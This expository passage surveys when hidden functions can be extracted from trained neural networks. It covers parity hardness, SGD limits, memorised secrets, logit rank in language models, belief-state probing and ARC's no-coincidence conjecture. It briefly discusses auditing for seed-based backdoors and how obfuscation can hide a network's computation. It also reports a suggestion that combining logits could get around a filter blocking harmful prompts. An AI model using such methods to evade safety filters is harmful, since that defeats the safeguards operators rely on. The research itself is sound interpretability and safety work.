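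For a parity problem, the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is secret, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Suppose the input x is a string of d random bits, and the label y(x) is 1 if the parity is even and −1 if it is odd. Let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) the rate at which the output changes as one particular weight changes. If training minimises half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

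average of p(x)g(x) − average of y(x)g(x).

Only the second average depends on the secret. It measures how strongly g correlates with the label.

No function can correlate strongly with many parities at once. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the parities for the subsets {1, 3} and {1, 2} agree when bits 2 and 3 are equal. This makes the parities behave like perpendicular directions, so by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a function g's correlations with all 2^d parities add up to the average of g². The average squared correlation is therefore 1/2^d of that total.

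With 100 bits, there are 2^100 possible subsets, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically about 10^15 times smaller than g. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about seven digits, so rounding errors would hide this part. Even with perfect arithmetic, estimating the average precisely enough would take about 10^30 examples. The bound applies to every architecture, so a wider or deeper network does not solve the problem.

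Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer, large enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. The labels had no noise, so Gaussian elimination would have found the secret easily.

Small secret sets are much easier because there are fewer of them. The same theorem gives these limits for 100 bits:

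| Bits in the secret set | Possible sets | Typical size of the informative part of the gradient, relative to g |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | At most 1 in 400 |
| 5 | 75 million | At most 1 in 9,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | At most 1 in 4 million |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | At most 1 in 3 × 10^14 |

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, studied gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs and adds a little random noise to each step. They proved that this method can efficiently learn the parity of a random set of k bits only if k stays fixed as the number of input bits grows. For parities of arbitrary sets, the method fails even if the noise is exponentially small.

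### From averages to real training

A statistical query algorithm learns only from approximate averages over the data. Kearns proved in 1998 that no such algorithm can learn parities efficiently. Since a gradient is an average, researchers often use statistical query results to predict what gradient descent can learn.

The formal connection between statistical queries and SGD is weak, however, as Barzilai and Shamir (2026) explain in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. In the statistical query model, an adversary may choose the errors in the averages, whereas the errors in SGD come from the random choice of examples and change throughout training.

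Barzilai and Shamir therefore prove limits for unmodified SGD with one example per step. They consider labels that depend on only a few directions in a d-dimensional space. If the gradient contains little information about those directions, random variation between examples dominates each step and the weights move roughly like a random walk. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.01. The proof shows that the weights stay about this poorly aligned with the relevant directions for a long time, provided rare examples don't dominate the gradient.

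SGD therefore cannot train two-layer networks to learn certain periodic functions, which are continuous relatives of parities, in a polynomial number of steps. For a function of one hidden direction in d dimensions, the number of examples SGD needs grows at least as fast as d^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. The "information exponent" k ≥ 2 is roughly the degree of the simplest pattern that connects the label to the hidden direction. With 1,000 dimensions, this is about a million examples for k = 3 and a trillion for k = 5, ignoring constant factors. Gradient descent can therefore find a hidden direction from a manageable number of examples if a simple pattern connects that direction to the label.

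The dimension complexity of a class of functions is the number of fixed features that a linear model needs to represent them all. According to *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026), this number is not a general lower bound on the running time of gradient-based training, although it had also been proposed as a limit. The paper leaves open whether ordinary SGD can achieve a similar result without added noise.

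### A network that can run any learning algorithm

Abbe and Sandon's other main theorem shows that if some efficient algorithm can learn a family of functions from samples, then SGD can learn the same family almost as accurately by training a specially built network of polynomial size. The limits therefore don't come from SGD itself.

The network starts out as a kind of computer, with some weights serving as memory and others forming circuits. Each training example changes the memory, and the circuits carry out the next steps of a chosen learning algorithm. For noiseless parities, that algorithm could be Gaussian elimination. The starting weights depend on the algorithm but contain no information about the secret subset.

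This works because SGD with one example per step lets the details of each example affect the weights, whereas averaging over all the data mixes those details together. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to larger batches. Suppose each gradient entry lies between −1 and 1, and the computer rounds it to a multiple of ρ. SGD can then imitate any efficient learner if the batch size is less than 1/(8ρ), so 13 bits of precision are enough for a batch of 1,000 examples. If the batch size is much larger than log(n)/ρ² for n input bits, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm.

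A proof that training avoids the hard cases must therefore use some property of the network and its starting weights. Abbe and Sandon's network is very different from one with random starting weights, and its design is obvious before training. They conjecture, though nobody has proved it, that SGD from a random start fails on any function whose correlation with the outputs of random networks shrinks faster than any polynomial.

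The specially built network can imitate only efficient learners, so their theorem has no effect on cryptographic hardness.

### Are natural-looking weights easier?

Real networks' weights often look random, so they might have some general property that makes the networks easy to learn. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) tested this idea for networks with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are drawn at random from a standard distribution such as the normal or uniform. The network adds up the outputs of its hidden ReLU units and limits the total to between 0 and 1.

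There is a proof that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these random networks from examples for every distribution of inputs, assuming that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random logical formulas from ones with a solution. Under that assumption, therefore, no property shared by at least 90 per cent of the networks is enough to make them easy to learn.

But the learner in this theorem gets only examples, and an adversary who knows the weights may choose the distribution of inputs. The networks are also small, with around 100 hidden units for 1,000 inputs, ignoring a constant factor, so someone with the weights would already have an exact and fairly short description of the function. The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume that random-looking weights make a function easy to learn, but it does not show that such weights are hard to read.

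### When the data contain the secret

The hopeful argument also holds only if the training data do not make the secret easy to find. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning through Internalization* how worked examples can teach a network a parity it could not feasibly learn from labels alone.

Suppose the secret set contains 50 of 100 bits. Each training example consists of the input bits and 50 running parities, the first for one secret bit, the second for two, and so on up to the full parity. Training then works as follows:

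1. The network learns to write out all the running parities. Each one depends on the previous one and a single new input bit, so there are only 100 candidates to consider at a time.
2. The researchers remove the first running parity from the data, and the network learns to compute the second directly from the input. It can already compute the first, so it only has to add one more bit.
3. They remove the remaining running parities one at a time in the same way, until the network computes the full parity in a single forward pass.

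This replaces a search among 10^29 sets with 50 small searches. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method takes polynomial time and produces a network that is correct on every input. The proof uses a simplified one-layer transformer whose weights are rounded to whole numbers after every stage and which has a fixed component that tests whether a number is odd.

In this case, the secret is easy to extract from the finished network, even though the function is hard to learn from labels. The network computes the parity by multiplying each input bit by a weight, adding up the results and testing whether the total is odd. It can be right on every input only if the weights for the secret positions are odd and the others are even, so the odd weights show which positions are secret.

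The researchers also trained ordinary two-layer networks on noisy parities of a secret set of 12 out of 25 input bits. Training failed with labels alone, but succeeded when they supplied running parities and gradually removed them. It also succeeded when each example included a random number of running parities, with no planned order. Text from books and the internet contains solutions that show different amounts of working, so language models might learn some difficult functions in a similar way, but these experiments did not test this.

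The method does not always produce the function in the worked examples. In another experiment, small transformers had to keep a running total modulo n over 15 to 25 steps. They failed when trained only on final totals but succeeded when trained on every intermediate total. After the researchers gradually removed the intermediate totals, many of the networks still gave the right final total more than 95 per cent of the time on ordinary inputs, but were often much less accurate on inputs with unusual sums. An exact counter extracted from these networks would therefore match their behaviour on typical inputs but not on some others.

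Extra width helped these networks more than extra depth. Tsilivis and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks do not work through the totals one layer at a time. Someone searching the layers for the counter's successive states might therefore not find them.

### Secrets from ordinary memorisation

One experiment tested whether ordinary training could hide memorised strings without any cryptography. The researchers trained small networks to recognise 16 secret 28-bit strings, testing one to three hidden layers and four activation functions.

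The experiment compared two kinds of training data. In the balanced version, half the examples were secret strings and half were random strings. In the version with "hard negatives", half were random strings and half were copies of the secrets in which each bit had a fixed chance of being flipped. The network had to reject any copy with even one wrong bit.

The researchers then tried to recover the secrets with several search methods. Some started from a random string and repeatedly changed one or two bits to raise the network's output. Others used gradients or read candidate strings from the signs of the weights. Each method was limited to about 2 per cent of the computation needed to test all 2^28 strings. With that much computation, random guessing would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets on average. The table shows the results of the best method for each type of network.

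| Hidden layers | Secrets found after balanced training | Secrets found after training with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.75 to 16 | 12.75 to 16 |
| 2 | 13.75 to 16 | 0.25 to 4.25 |
| 3 | 9.5 to 14.5 | 0.25 to 2 |

The ranges cover the four activation functions. In an exhaustive check, the deeper networks trained with hard negatives scored all 16 secrets above every other string, so poor learning does not explain why the searches failed. A likely explanation is that balanced training lets the output rise gradually as a string gets closer to a secret, and a search can follow this rise. Hard negatives train the network to give near misses a low score.

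A transformer was also trained to guess a network's secrets from its weights. The test used 7,680 networks with three hidden layers and 64-bit secrets. On networks it had not seen, the transformer's best 16 guesses included an average of 1.82 secrets, and its best 1,024 included 3.28. Reading the signs of the weights found 1.51, or 1.68 with a further search, and the other search methods found almost none. For 34-bit secrets in narrower networks, the transformer's best 1,024 guesses included fewer than 0.1 secrets on average.

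These failures weaken the hopeful argument, because nobody designed the weights or obfuscated the computation. They do not prove that the secrets are computationally hard to extract, since a better method might find them. Training could store these secrets because they were in the data, so anyone with the data could look them up.

The researchers therefore suggest that studying the training process may be more useful than trying to recover secrets from weights alone. Someone who already knows what a network memorised still needs to know how it generalises. The researchers propose, for example, giving the weight-reading transformer the secrets as well as the weights and having it predict which other strings the network would accept.

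### What the training record adds

A full training record includes the program, the data, the random seeds and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Each of these can make extraction easier.

The data may contain the secret directly, as in the memorisation experiment, or in a form that is easy to decode. In worked parity examples, the difference between two successive running parities gives the value of one secret bit. Each example rules out about half of the wrong positions for that bit, so a dozen examples are usually enough to find the right position among 100.

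An auditor who supplies the seeds and reruns training can rule out backdoors that rely on altered random numbers. The auditor could also remove an item from the data, retrain and see which behaviour changed, although this would take a lot of compute for a large network.

Checkpoints can show an algorithm before later training makes it harder to see. An early checkpoint of the parity network writes out every running parity, but the final network gives only the answer. In the version with integer weights, comparing checkpoints from successive stages should also reveal the secret positions one at a time.

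Many of the cryptographic proofs assume that the reader lacks a key. A complete training record also removes this assumption, because honest training uses no information beyond the program, the data and the seeds. Extraction may still be hard. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, even honest training leaves close collisions that no efficient algorithm can find. The training record would not help find them, because anyone could produce such a record by taking the random first layer and training the rest of the network honestly.

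It is still a conjecture that networks trained from random weights on ordinary data avoid the hard cases. A proof of Abbe and Sandon's conjecture would rule out some functions that such networks could otherwise contain. Someone would still have to prove that an efficient procedure can extract the functions that these networks do learn.

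## Do real trained networks have structure that makes extraction easier?

If ordinary training reliably gave networks some simple structure, an extraction procedure could use it, even though no efficient procedure works for every network. Researchers have found candidates for such structure in the predictions of large language models and in the internal activity of much smaller networks.

### Rank in log-probabilities

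The query algorithms for HMMs are efficient only when the matrix of future probabilities given histories has low rank. Golowich and colleagues point out that this matrix does not have low rank for language models. If we sample a moderate number of histories, their likely continuations hardly overlap, so no history's row in the matrix is close to a combination of the others. For example, a sentence that could plausibly continue a recipe has almost no chance of continuing a court judgment.

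Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, use logarithms instead. Their matrix has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. The entry is the centred log-probability, or logit,

log Pr(z | h, f) − average over all tokens y of log Pr(y | h, f).

Each row contains everything needed to continue its history one token at a time. The logit rank of a model is the largest rank of any such matrix.

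When the only future is the empty one, a language model's architecture limits the rank. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix, so the rank can't exceed the vector's length. This limit isn't guaranteed for longer futures, because the network processes the history and the future together.

The two kinds of rank can be very different. Suppose a source emits 50 random bits and then repeats them, flipping each copied bit with probability 0.1. Each of the 2^50 possible histories leads to a different distribution over copies, and the ordinary rank is 2^50. But the log-odds of each copied bit are about 2.2 or −2.2, depending on one earlier bit, so the logit rank is only 50.

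A small ordinary rank doesn't guarantee a small logit rank either. The two-state HMM has ordinary rank 2, but its exact logit rank grows with the length of the strings, because its probabilities are linear in the belief state and their logarithms are not. A method for models of low logit rank therefore won't necessarily extract HMMs.

### The equivalent recurrent model

Golowich and colleagues prove that a model over strings of fixed length has logit rank at most d exactly when a simple recurrent model with d internal numbers can reproduce it. They call this a time-varying input-switched affine network, after a design that Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 because it was easy to interpret. It keeps a list x of d numbers and repeats two steps:

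1. Multiply x by a matrix to get a logit for each token, convert the logits to probabilities, and draw a token.
2. Multiply x by another matrix, which depends on the token drawn and the position in the string.

Unlike an observable operator model, this one can't produce negative probabilities, because it calculates them with exponentials.

The noisy parity HMM has a very small model of this form. Golowich and colleagues note that a logit rank of 2 is enough, and if the matrices may change with position, a single number x suffices. x starts at 1 and changes sign whenever a secret position contains a 1. If the noise rate is 0.1, the log-odds that the label is 1 are −2.2x.

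If LPN is hard, a low logit rank does not make a model efficiently learnable from samples, so any efficient method that relies on low logit rank must also use queries.

### Measurements on language models

Golowich and colleagues measured the logits of five trained models: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Mamba-1.4b and Gemma-1b. The number in each name is the model's approximate weight count in billions. Mamba is recurrent and the others are transformers. They cut text into about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. The full matrix of logits would have around 10^13 entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow it.

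They then calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each additional rank contributes. The i-th value was roughly proportional to i^−α, where α depended on the model. The rank needed for a given relative error stays bounded as the matrix grows if α is above 0.5, but increases in proportion to the matrix's size if α is below 0.5.

For most of the trained models α was slightly above 0.5, and for OLMo-7b it was about 0.536. It hardly changed when the researchers used matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries. Before training, α for OLMo-1b was about 0.374. Training therefore creates this structure, and checkpoints of OLMo-1b show that most of the change happens early.

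An exponent just above the threshold is weak evidence that a usefully small rank exists. The relative error scales as the rank raised to the power 0.5 − α, and for OLMo-7b this power is −0.036. At that rate, halving the error on a very large matrix would require increasing the rank by a factor of more than 200 million.

Golowich and colleagues made a second measurement on OLMo2-1b that is closer to what a learning algorithm needs. They used the model to generate 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens, then measured the average absolute error in the logits for ranks from 5 to 500. The error followed a power law in the rank with an exponent of about −0.1. Increasing the rank a hundredfold reduces the error by only about 37 per cent, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank.

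The error was almost the same in matrices with half or a quarter as many entries. Golowich and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern would hold for the full matrix. That is a long extrapolation, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 histories of 20 tokens.

### Writing one prompt as a combination of others

If the matrix has approximately low rank, the row for one history should be close to a weighted sum of the rows for others. Golowich and colleagues tested whether these relationships were a property of the model or an accident of the futures they had chosen. When they shuffled all the tokens among the futures to produce nonsense, many of the same linear relationships still held. The relationships also largely carried over from one language model to another.

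They then used the relationships to generate text. For each of 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, they found coefficients that expressed the target's row as a combination of rows for other histories. To choose each new token, they ran the model on the other histories, each followed by the text generated so far, and combined the resulting logits using the same coefficients. The model never received the target prompt during this stage.

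This worked to some extent even when all the other histories were random tokens. Across 15 tokens, the predictions were closer to the model's actual predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. The generated text usually contained information from the target prompt.

However, to calculate the weights, the researchers first had to run the model on the target prompt followed by many futures. They suggest another model could supply the weights instead, which might let someone get around a filter that blocks harmful prompts, but they leave this for future work.

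### Learning a model from its logits

The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning a model whose logit rank is exactly d, using queries that return the logits after any chosen prefix. Golowich and colleagues extend this to models with approximately low logit rank. Like the algorithms of Angluin and of Kakade and colleagues, theirs builds up a list of test futures from its own mistakes:

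1. It samples many histories of each length and picks a small basis, using the current test futures to compare them.
2. It samples new strings from the model and tries to express each prefix as a combination of basis histories.
3. It checks these combinations on further futures. If one gives the wrong logit, the algorithm adds that future to the tests and starts again.
4. When the checks stop finding errors, it returns the basis, the test futures and the logits it has recorded.

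Each failed check reveals a direction in d-dimensional space that the earlier tests barely covered. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this can happen only about d times at each position, so the process must end.

Logarithms make the tests harder to choose than in the algorithms for ordinary rank, because tokens that almost never occur can still matter. Suppose two histories give a pair of tokens the logits (100, 0) and (100, 50). The first token is practically certain in both cases, so no feasible number of samples would reveal a difference. If a combination multiplies these logits by 0.01, they become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the first token's probability is 0.73 in one case and 0.62 in the other. The algorithm therefore can't choose all its tests in advance by sampling, and has to choose some after it sees which combinations arise.

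The coefficients can also grow exponentially along a string. Liu and Moitra controlled errors by projecting onto a convex set, but this is no longer efficient when the probabilities are exponentials of the quantities being combined. The new algorithm instead solves for the coefficients at every position at once, with a limit on their size. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

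The new algorithm has an important advantage over Liu and Moitra's for real networks. Theirs may query prefixes that the model would almost never produce, and a trained network's behaviour on those prefixes might not fit any simple pattern. The new algorithm queries only strings that join the start of one sampled string to a piece of another, with an arbitrary token between them. The logits therefore have to be close to low-rank only on average over such strings, which is what the OLMo2-1b experiment measured.

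The procedure produces a program that generates text without the original network. This program solves a linear program for every token and is not necessarily an input-switched affine network, so the procedure does not return the simple recurrent model that motivated it.

### How far the theorem is from the measurements

The guarantee is meaningful at rank d only if the average logit error is below d^−9.5, even if we ignore every other factor. In the experiment, the error fell roughly as d^−0.1. At rank 500, d^−9.5 is about 2 × 10^−26, while d^−0.1 is about 0.54. The gap widens with rank because the permitted error shrinks much faster than the actual error.

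The other factors are also large, and for strings of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, they reduce the permitted error at rank 500 to around 10^−86. Even if the logits fit a low-rank matrix almost exactly, the bound on the number of queries is about 5 × 10^36 for a total variation distance of 0.1. These bounds come from a proof and could be far from what the algorithm needs in practice.

Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the difference in exponents and list as an open problem whether the permitted error has to depend on the rank at all. If it didn't, the measured structure would be much more useful, though an error that halves only when the rank grows a thousandfold would still be a serious obstacle.

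They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a network that writes children's stories and has about 8 million weights. With a rank of 4,000, the learned model produced readable but not always sensible openings. In one, a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper". This is evidence that the approach can capture some of a real network's behaviour outside the theorem's conditions.

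However, the learned model is not obviously simpler than the network. An input-switched affine network with 4,000 internal numbers has a matrix of 16 million entries for each token, and each matrix has twice as many entries as TinyStories-8M has weights. The internal numbers also have no labels and, as in an observable operator model, are not unique.

### Looking for belief states

Low logit rank is a property of a network's predictions, so measuring it doesn't require looking inside the network. Shai and colleagues instead looked for a known probabilistic model in a transformer's internal activity. They generated training data from small HMMs, trained a transformer on each HMM's data, and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

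One of their HMMs, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three symbols. A belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. The belief states that can arise from different histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers calculated the correct belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to find which weighted sums of the residual stream's 64 numbers best matched them.

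The result closely matched the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical distance of 0.02 from the correct point. The fit remained good when the regression used 20 per cent of the data and was tested on the rest. When the belief states were randomly reassigned to different inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also became clearer as training went on, so it did not come from the regression or the architecture alone.

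Mess3 is a fairly easy test, because histories with different belief states also have different predictions for the next symbol, so a network that predicts well must distinguish them anyway. A second HMM repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a good predictor has to remember it to predict the third. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can be in 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit.

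In this case no single layer contained a good linear copy of the belief state, but all the layers together did. Distances between pairs of points in this copy correlated much more strongly with distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information about the more distant future that its next prediction did not require.

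A network can predict well without storing belief states in this linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second HMM's output perfectly, but a linear regression does not recover the belief states from it. Training happened to produce the linear form in these experiments.

### From checking a model to finding one

The method in these experiments is useful for checking a proposed model, but it doesn't extract one. The regression needs the correct belief state for each input, which the researchers could calculate only because they had written the HMM themselves. Someone who has only the network would have to find the hidden states and their transition probabilities before running the same test.

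The choice of HMM also matters, since many HMMs produce the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent the belief states of a minimal HMM, because those states capture the distinctions that affect predictions. They tested only whether the belief states were present, not whether the network used them to carry out Bayesian updates. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) examined this in small transformers and concluded that attention, which combines information from different positions, carries out a restricted form of Bayesian updating.

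The HMMs were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could store only a compressed version.

A predictor could compress its beliefs by keeping a separate belief about each part of the world. In the earlier example of 50 independent HMMs, it could store one number for each HMM instead of 2^50 joint probabilities. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026) tested this on synthetic data made from several hidden processes. The transformers represented each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, so the number of dimensions grew linearly, not exponentially, with the number of processes. They tended to do this early in training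 even when the processes were not fully independent, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

If an extraction procedure could find the subspaces, it could try to recover a small model from each, which could help with the exponential ranks that make the general query algorithms impractical. But the experimenters again knew what the separate processes were, and natural language is unlikely to have such clearly defined independent parts.

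### Recovering a decision tree from the weights

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) shows how linear representations can help when nobody knows the answer in advance. Distillation replaces a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves in nearly the same way. In the paper's formal version, PAC-distillation (for "probably approximately correct"), the algorithm receives the complete source model and random inputs from some distribution. With high probability, it must return a model from a chosen simpler class that disagrees with the source on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

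An ordinary PAC-learner sees the correct labels for its examples but not the model that produced them, so distillation can't be harder than learning.

Extracting a function from a network can be much easier than learning it from examples. Suppose a network computes a function of 1,000 bits that depends on only 10 of them. Researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of 1000^10, or 10^30, steps. With the network, we can look for two inputs that give different outputs. A binary search over the bits where they differ then takes about ten evaluations to find one that affects the output. Finding all 10 relevant bits and recording the output for each of their 1,024 combinations takes roughly 7,000 evaluations, ignoring constant factors.

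Queries are less helpful if the network computes a decision tree. Boix-Adserà cites a proof that finding the tree from queries alone is NP-hard for general input distributions. Even for uniformly random inputs, the best earlier query algorithm took more than polynomial time in the size of the tree.

Boix-Adserà's algorithm uses the network's internal activations. Each path from the top of a decision tree corresponds to a condition on the input, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0". He assumes that for every path, including paths that stop partway, some weighted sum of the activations is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The weights in the sum must not be too large.

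The algorithm can then search for the tree one test at a time:

1. It starts with the empty condition, which is always true.
2. It extends a condition with one more bit and uses linear regression to check whether the activations represent the result.
3. It keeps the extensions that pass and tries to extend them in turn.
4. It assembles a tree from the conditions it has found.

With 100 input bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^16 possible conditions on 10 of them. The search avoids most of these because it extends a condition only if the network represents it, and bounded weighted sums of a limited number of activations can't represent too many conditions.

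For uniformly random inputs, the algorithm takes polynomial time. For other distributions, the time can also grow with 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree, so it is polynomial only for shallow trees. A network that recognises 28-bit secrets, like those in the memorisation experiment, computes a tree at least 28 tests deep, so 2^r is at least 2^28, the number of strings an exhaustive search would try. If the inputs are uniformly random, a tree that always answers "no" is accurate enough, so the theorem does not help find the secrets in that case either.

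Boix-Adserà also proves that few examples are needed when the simpler class can match every source model as closely as required. Ignoring a constant factor, about 700 examples are enough for an error of 1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, however large the two classes are. The result bounds only the number of examples, and the algorithm may take far too long to run.

He also reports extracting trees from deep networks that he had trained to compute them, without giving the algorithm any description of the tree. But the algorithm requires a network that computes a small tree, and it builds every condition from a short list of basic tests. It is unclear what the corresponding tests would be for a network that takes images or text as input. A network's designer could also avoid representing the intermediate conditions linearly, as the handmade transformer does with belief states, and obfuscation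 might have the same effect.

### Automata and programs from small recurrent networks

A recurrent network is a more natural source for an automaton because it already updates an internal state after each symbol. But this state is a list of continuously varying numbers, so the automaton's states are not immediately visible.

In their adaptation of Angluin's L*, mentioned earlier, Weiss and colleagues divide the network's internal states into regions and treat each region as one state of an automaton. They compare this automaton with the one that L* proposes. If the two disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. The algorithm gives the string to L* as a counterexample if L*'s automaton is wrong, and otherwise divides the regions more finely. This procedure replaces L*'s equivalence queries.

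The method sometimes found strings that networks misclassified despite perfect accuracy on their test data. A faithful extraction has to reproduce these errors.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) presents MIPS, a method for extracting computer programs from small recurrent networks trained on algorithmic tasks such as adding binary numbers. MIPS tries to rewrite a network's internal states as whole numbers or bits, which gives a finite-state machine. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the machine's updates and outputs, and writes them as Python code.

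MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, which worked from the task rather than a network's weights, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. The benchmark included only tasks that a small recurrent network could learn, so a network with a simple internal state existed for every task, but MIPS still failed on nearly half of them.

### Assumptions and scale

The methods that return a readable model have so far worked only on small networks, while the evidence from larger networks concerns compact prediction.

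| Approach | Structure it relies on | What it provides | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from logits (Golowich and colleagues) | Logits very close to a low-rank matrix on average, plus queries | A program that generates text | Rank measured in models of up to 7 billion weights; learning tried on one of 8 million |
| Belief-state regression (Shai and colleagues) | Linear belief states, from an HMM known in advance | A check on a proposed model | HMMs with three to five states |
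| Distillation into trees (Boix-Adserà) | A small tree whose path conditions are all linear in the activations | A decision tree | Networks trained to compute decision trees |
| Program extraction (MIPS) | Internal states that fit a pattern of whole numbers or bits | Python code | 62 small algorithmic tasks |

Only the first of these approaches has a theorem about models that resemble language models, but the measured error is far too large for that theorem to apply.

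## Could a full explanation exist even where finding it is hard?

A network may have a good explanation even if no efficient procedure can extract a model from its weights. In the Jane Street puzzle, one sentence about MD5 and a bug involving the text's length explained almost everything the network did. Alex found that explanation only after many failed attempts, but anyone he told could have tested it in minutes.

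An explanation can exist even if it is hard to find, and whether it can be checked efficiently is a separate question. If a logical formula has a solution, that solution is short and easy to check, even though finding it is NP-hard. But there may be no short proof that a formula has no solution. A list of every failed assignment would prove it, but that list is exponentially long. A short, checkable proof always exists exactly when NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

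This matters for neural networks because many safety claims, such as "no input makes the network reveal a password", have the same form as "this formula has no solution".

### The no-coincidence conjecture

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes that short explanations exist when a claim would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. ARC, which studies mathematical explanations of neural networks, builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

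ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. The circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, that makes V accept.
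- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should send each to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. If the circuit behaved like a truly random permutation, the probability of having none would be about 10^−445.

Some circuits have property P for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice could identify the gates that do this. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a reason that fits in a short advice string, and that a single verifier can recognise all of these reasons.

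ARC first considered circuits that return 1 on every input, but a verifier could test for that without any advice by running the circuit on random inputs. Sampling does not help with property P when n is large. If n is 100, a typical circuit violates the property on only about one in 2^100 of the relevant inputs.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

Checking property P is at least as hard as checking that a formula has no solution. Given a formula with n variables, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits and flips the last block unless the first block satisfies the formula. A last block of zeros stays unchanged only when the first block is a solution, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula has no solution.

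If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The conjecture is much weaker because it allows V to accept up to 1 per cent of random circuits.

V cannot avoid some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The expected number of violations among those 2n bits is only one, so the circuit has about a 37 per cent chance of having property P. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and nothing obvious distinguishes these circuits from the rest. Advice that the first n bits are unchanged should therefore be enough for V to accept, even though V will sometimes be wrong. Such advice makes the property plausible but does not prove it.

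### The pressure from obfuscated circuits

The conjecture makes no claim about how to find the advice. This is important because the conjecture covers every circuit with property P, including circuits that someone has obfuscated to hide how they work.

Suppose a designer starts with a circuit that has property P for a simple reason, then obfuscates it into another reversible circuit. Short advice still exists, consisting of the original circuit, the reason it has P, and the obfuscator's random choices. V can rerun the obfuscator with those choices and check that it produces the same obfuscated circuit. If there is also a short proof that the obfuscator never changes a circuit's function, V can confirm that the obfuscated circuit has P. Someone who has only the obfuscated circuit might have no efficient way to recover this advice.

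Hardness results for extraction therefore don't refute the conjecture, but a single verifier V, fixed in advance, must handle every possible method of obfuscation, including those nobody has invented. A family of circuits that had property P without any short, checkable reason would refute the conjecture.

ARC says such a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction. It expects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are probably too weak to prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. A proof that V exists would fall short of ARC's goal if V accepted advice that didn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

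### Random neural networks as a baseline

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a neural network version of the conjecture. They first need random networks that behave like random functions, because if a network tends to give similar outputs for different inputs, a striking pattern across its outputs may not be much of a coincidence.

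The paper's main theorem concerns two inputs, neither a multiple of the other, passed through a wide network with random Gaussian weights. The weights are scaled so that the typical size of the values stays constant from layer to layer. The correlation between the values for the two inputs shrinks towards zero with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard normal distribution.

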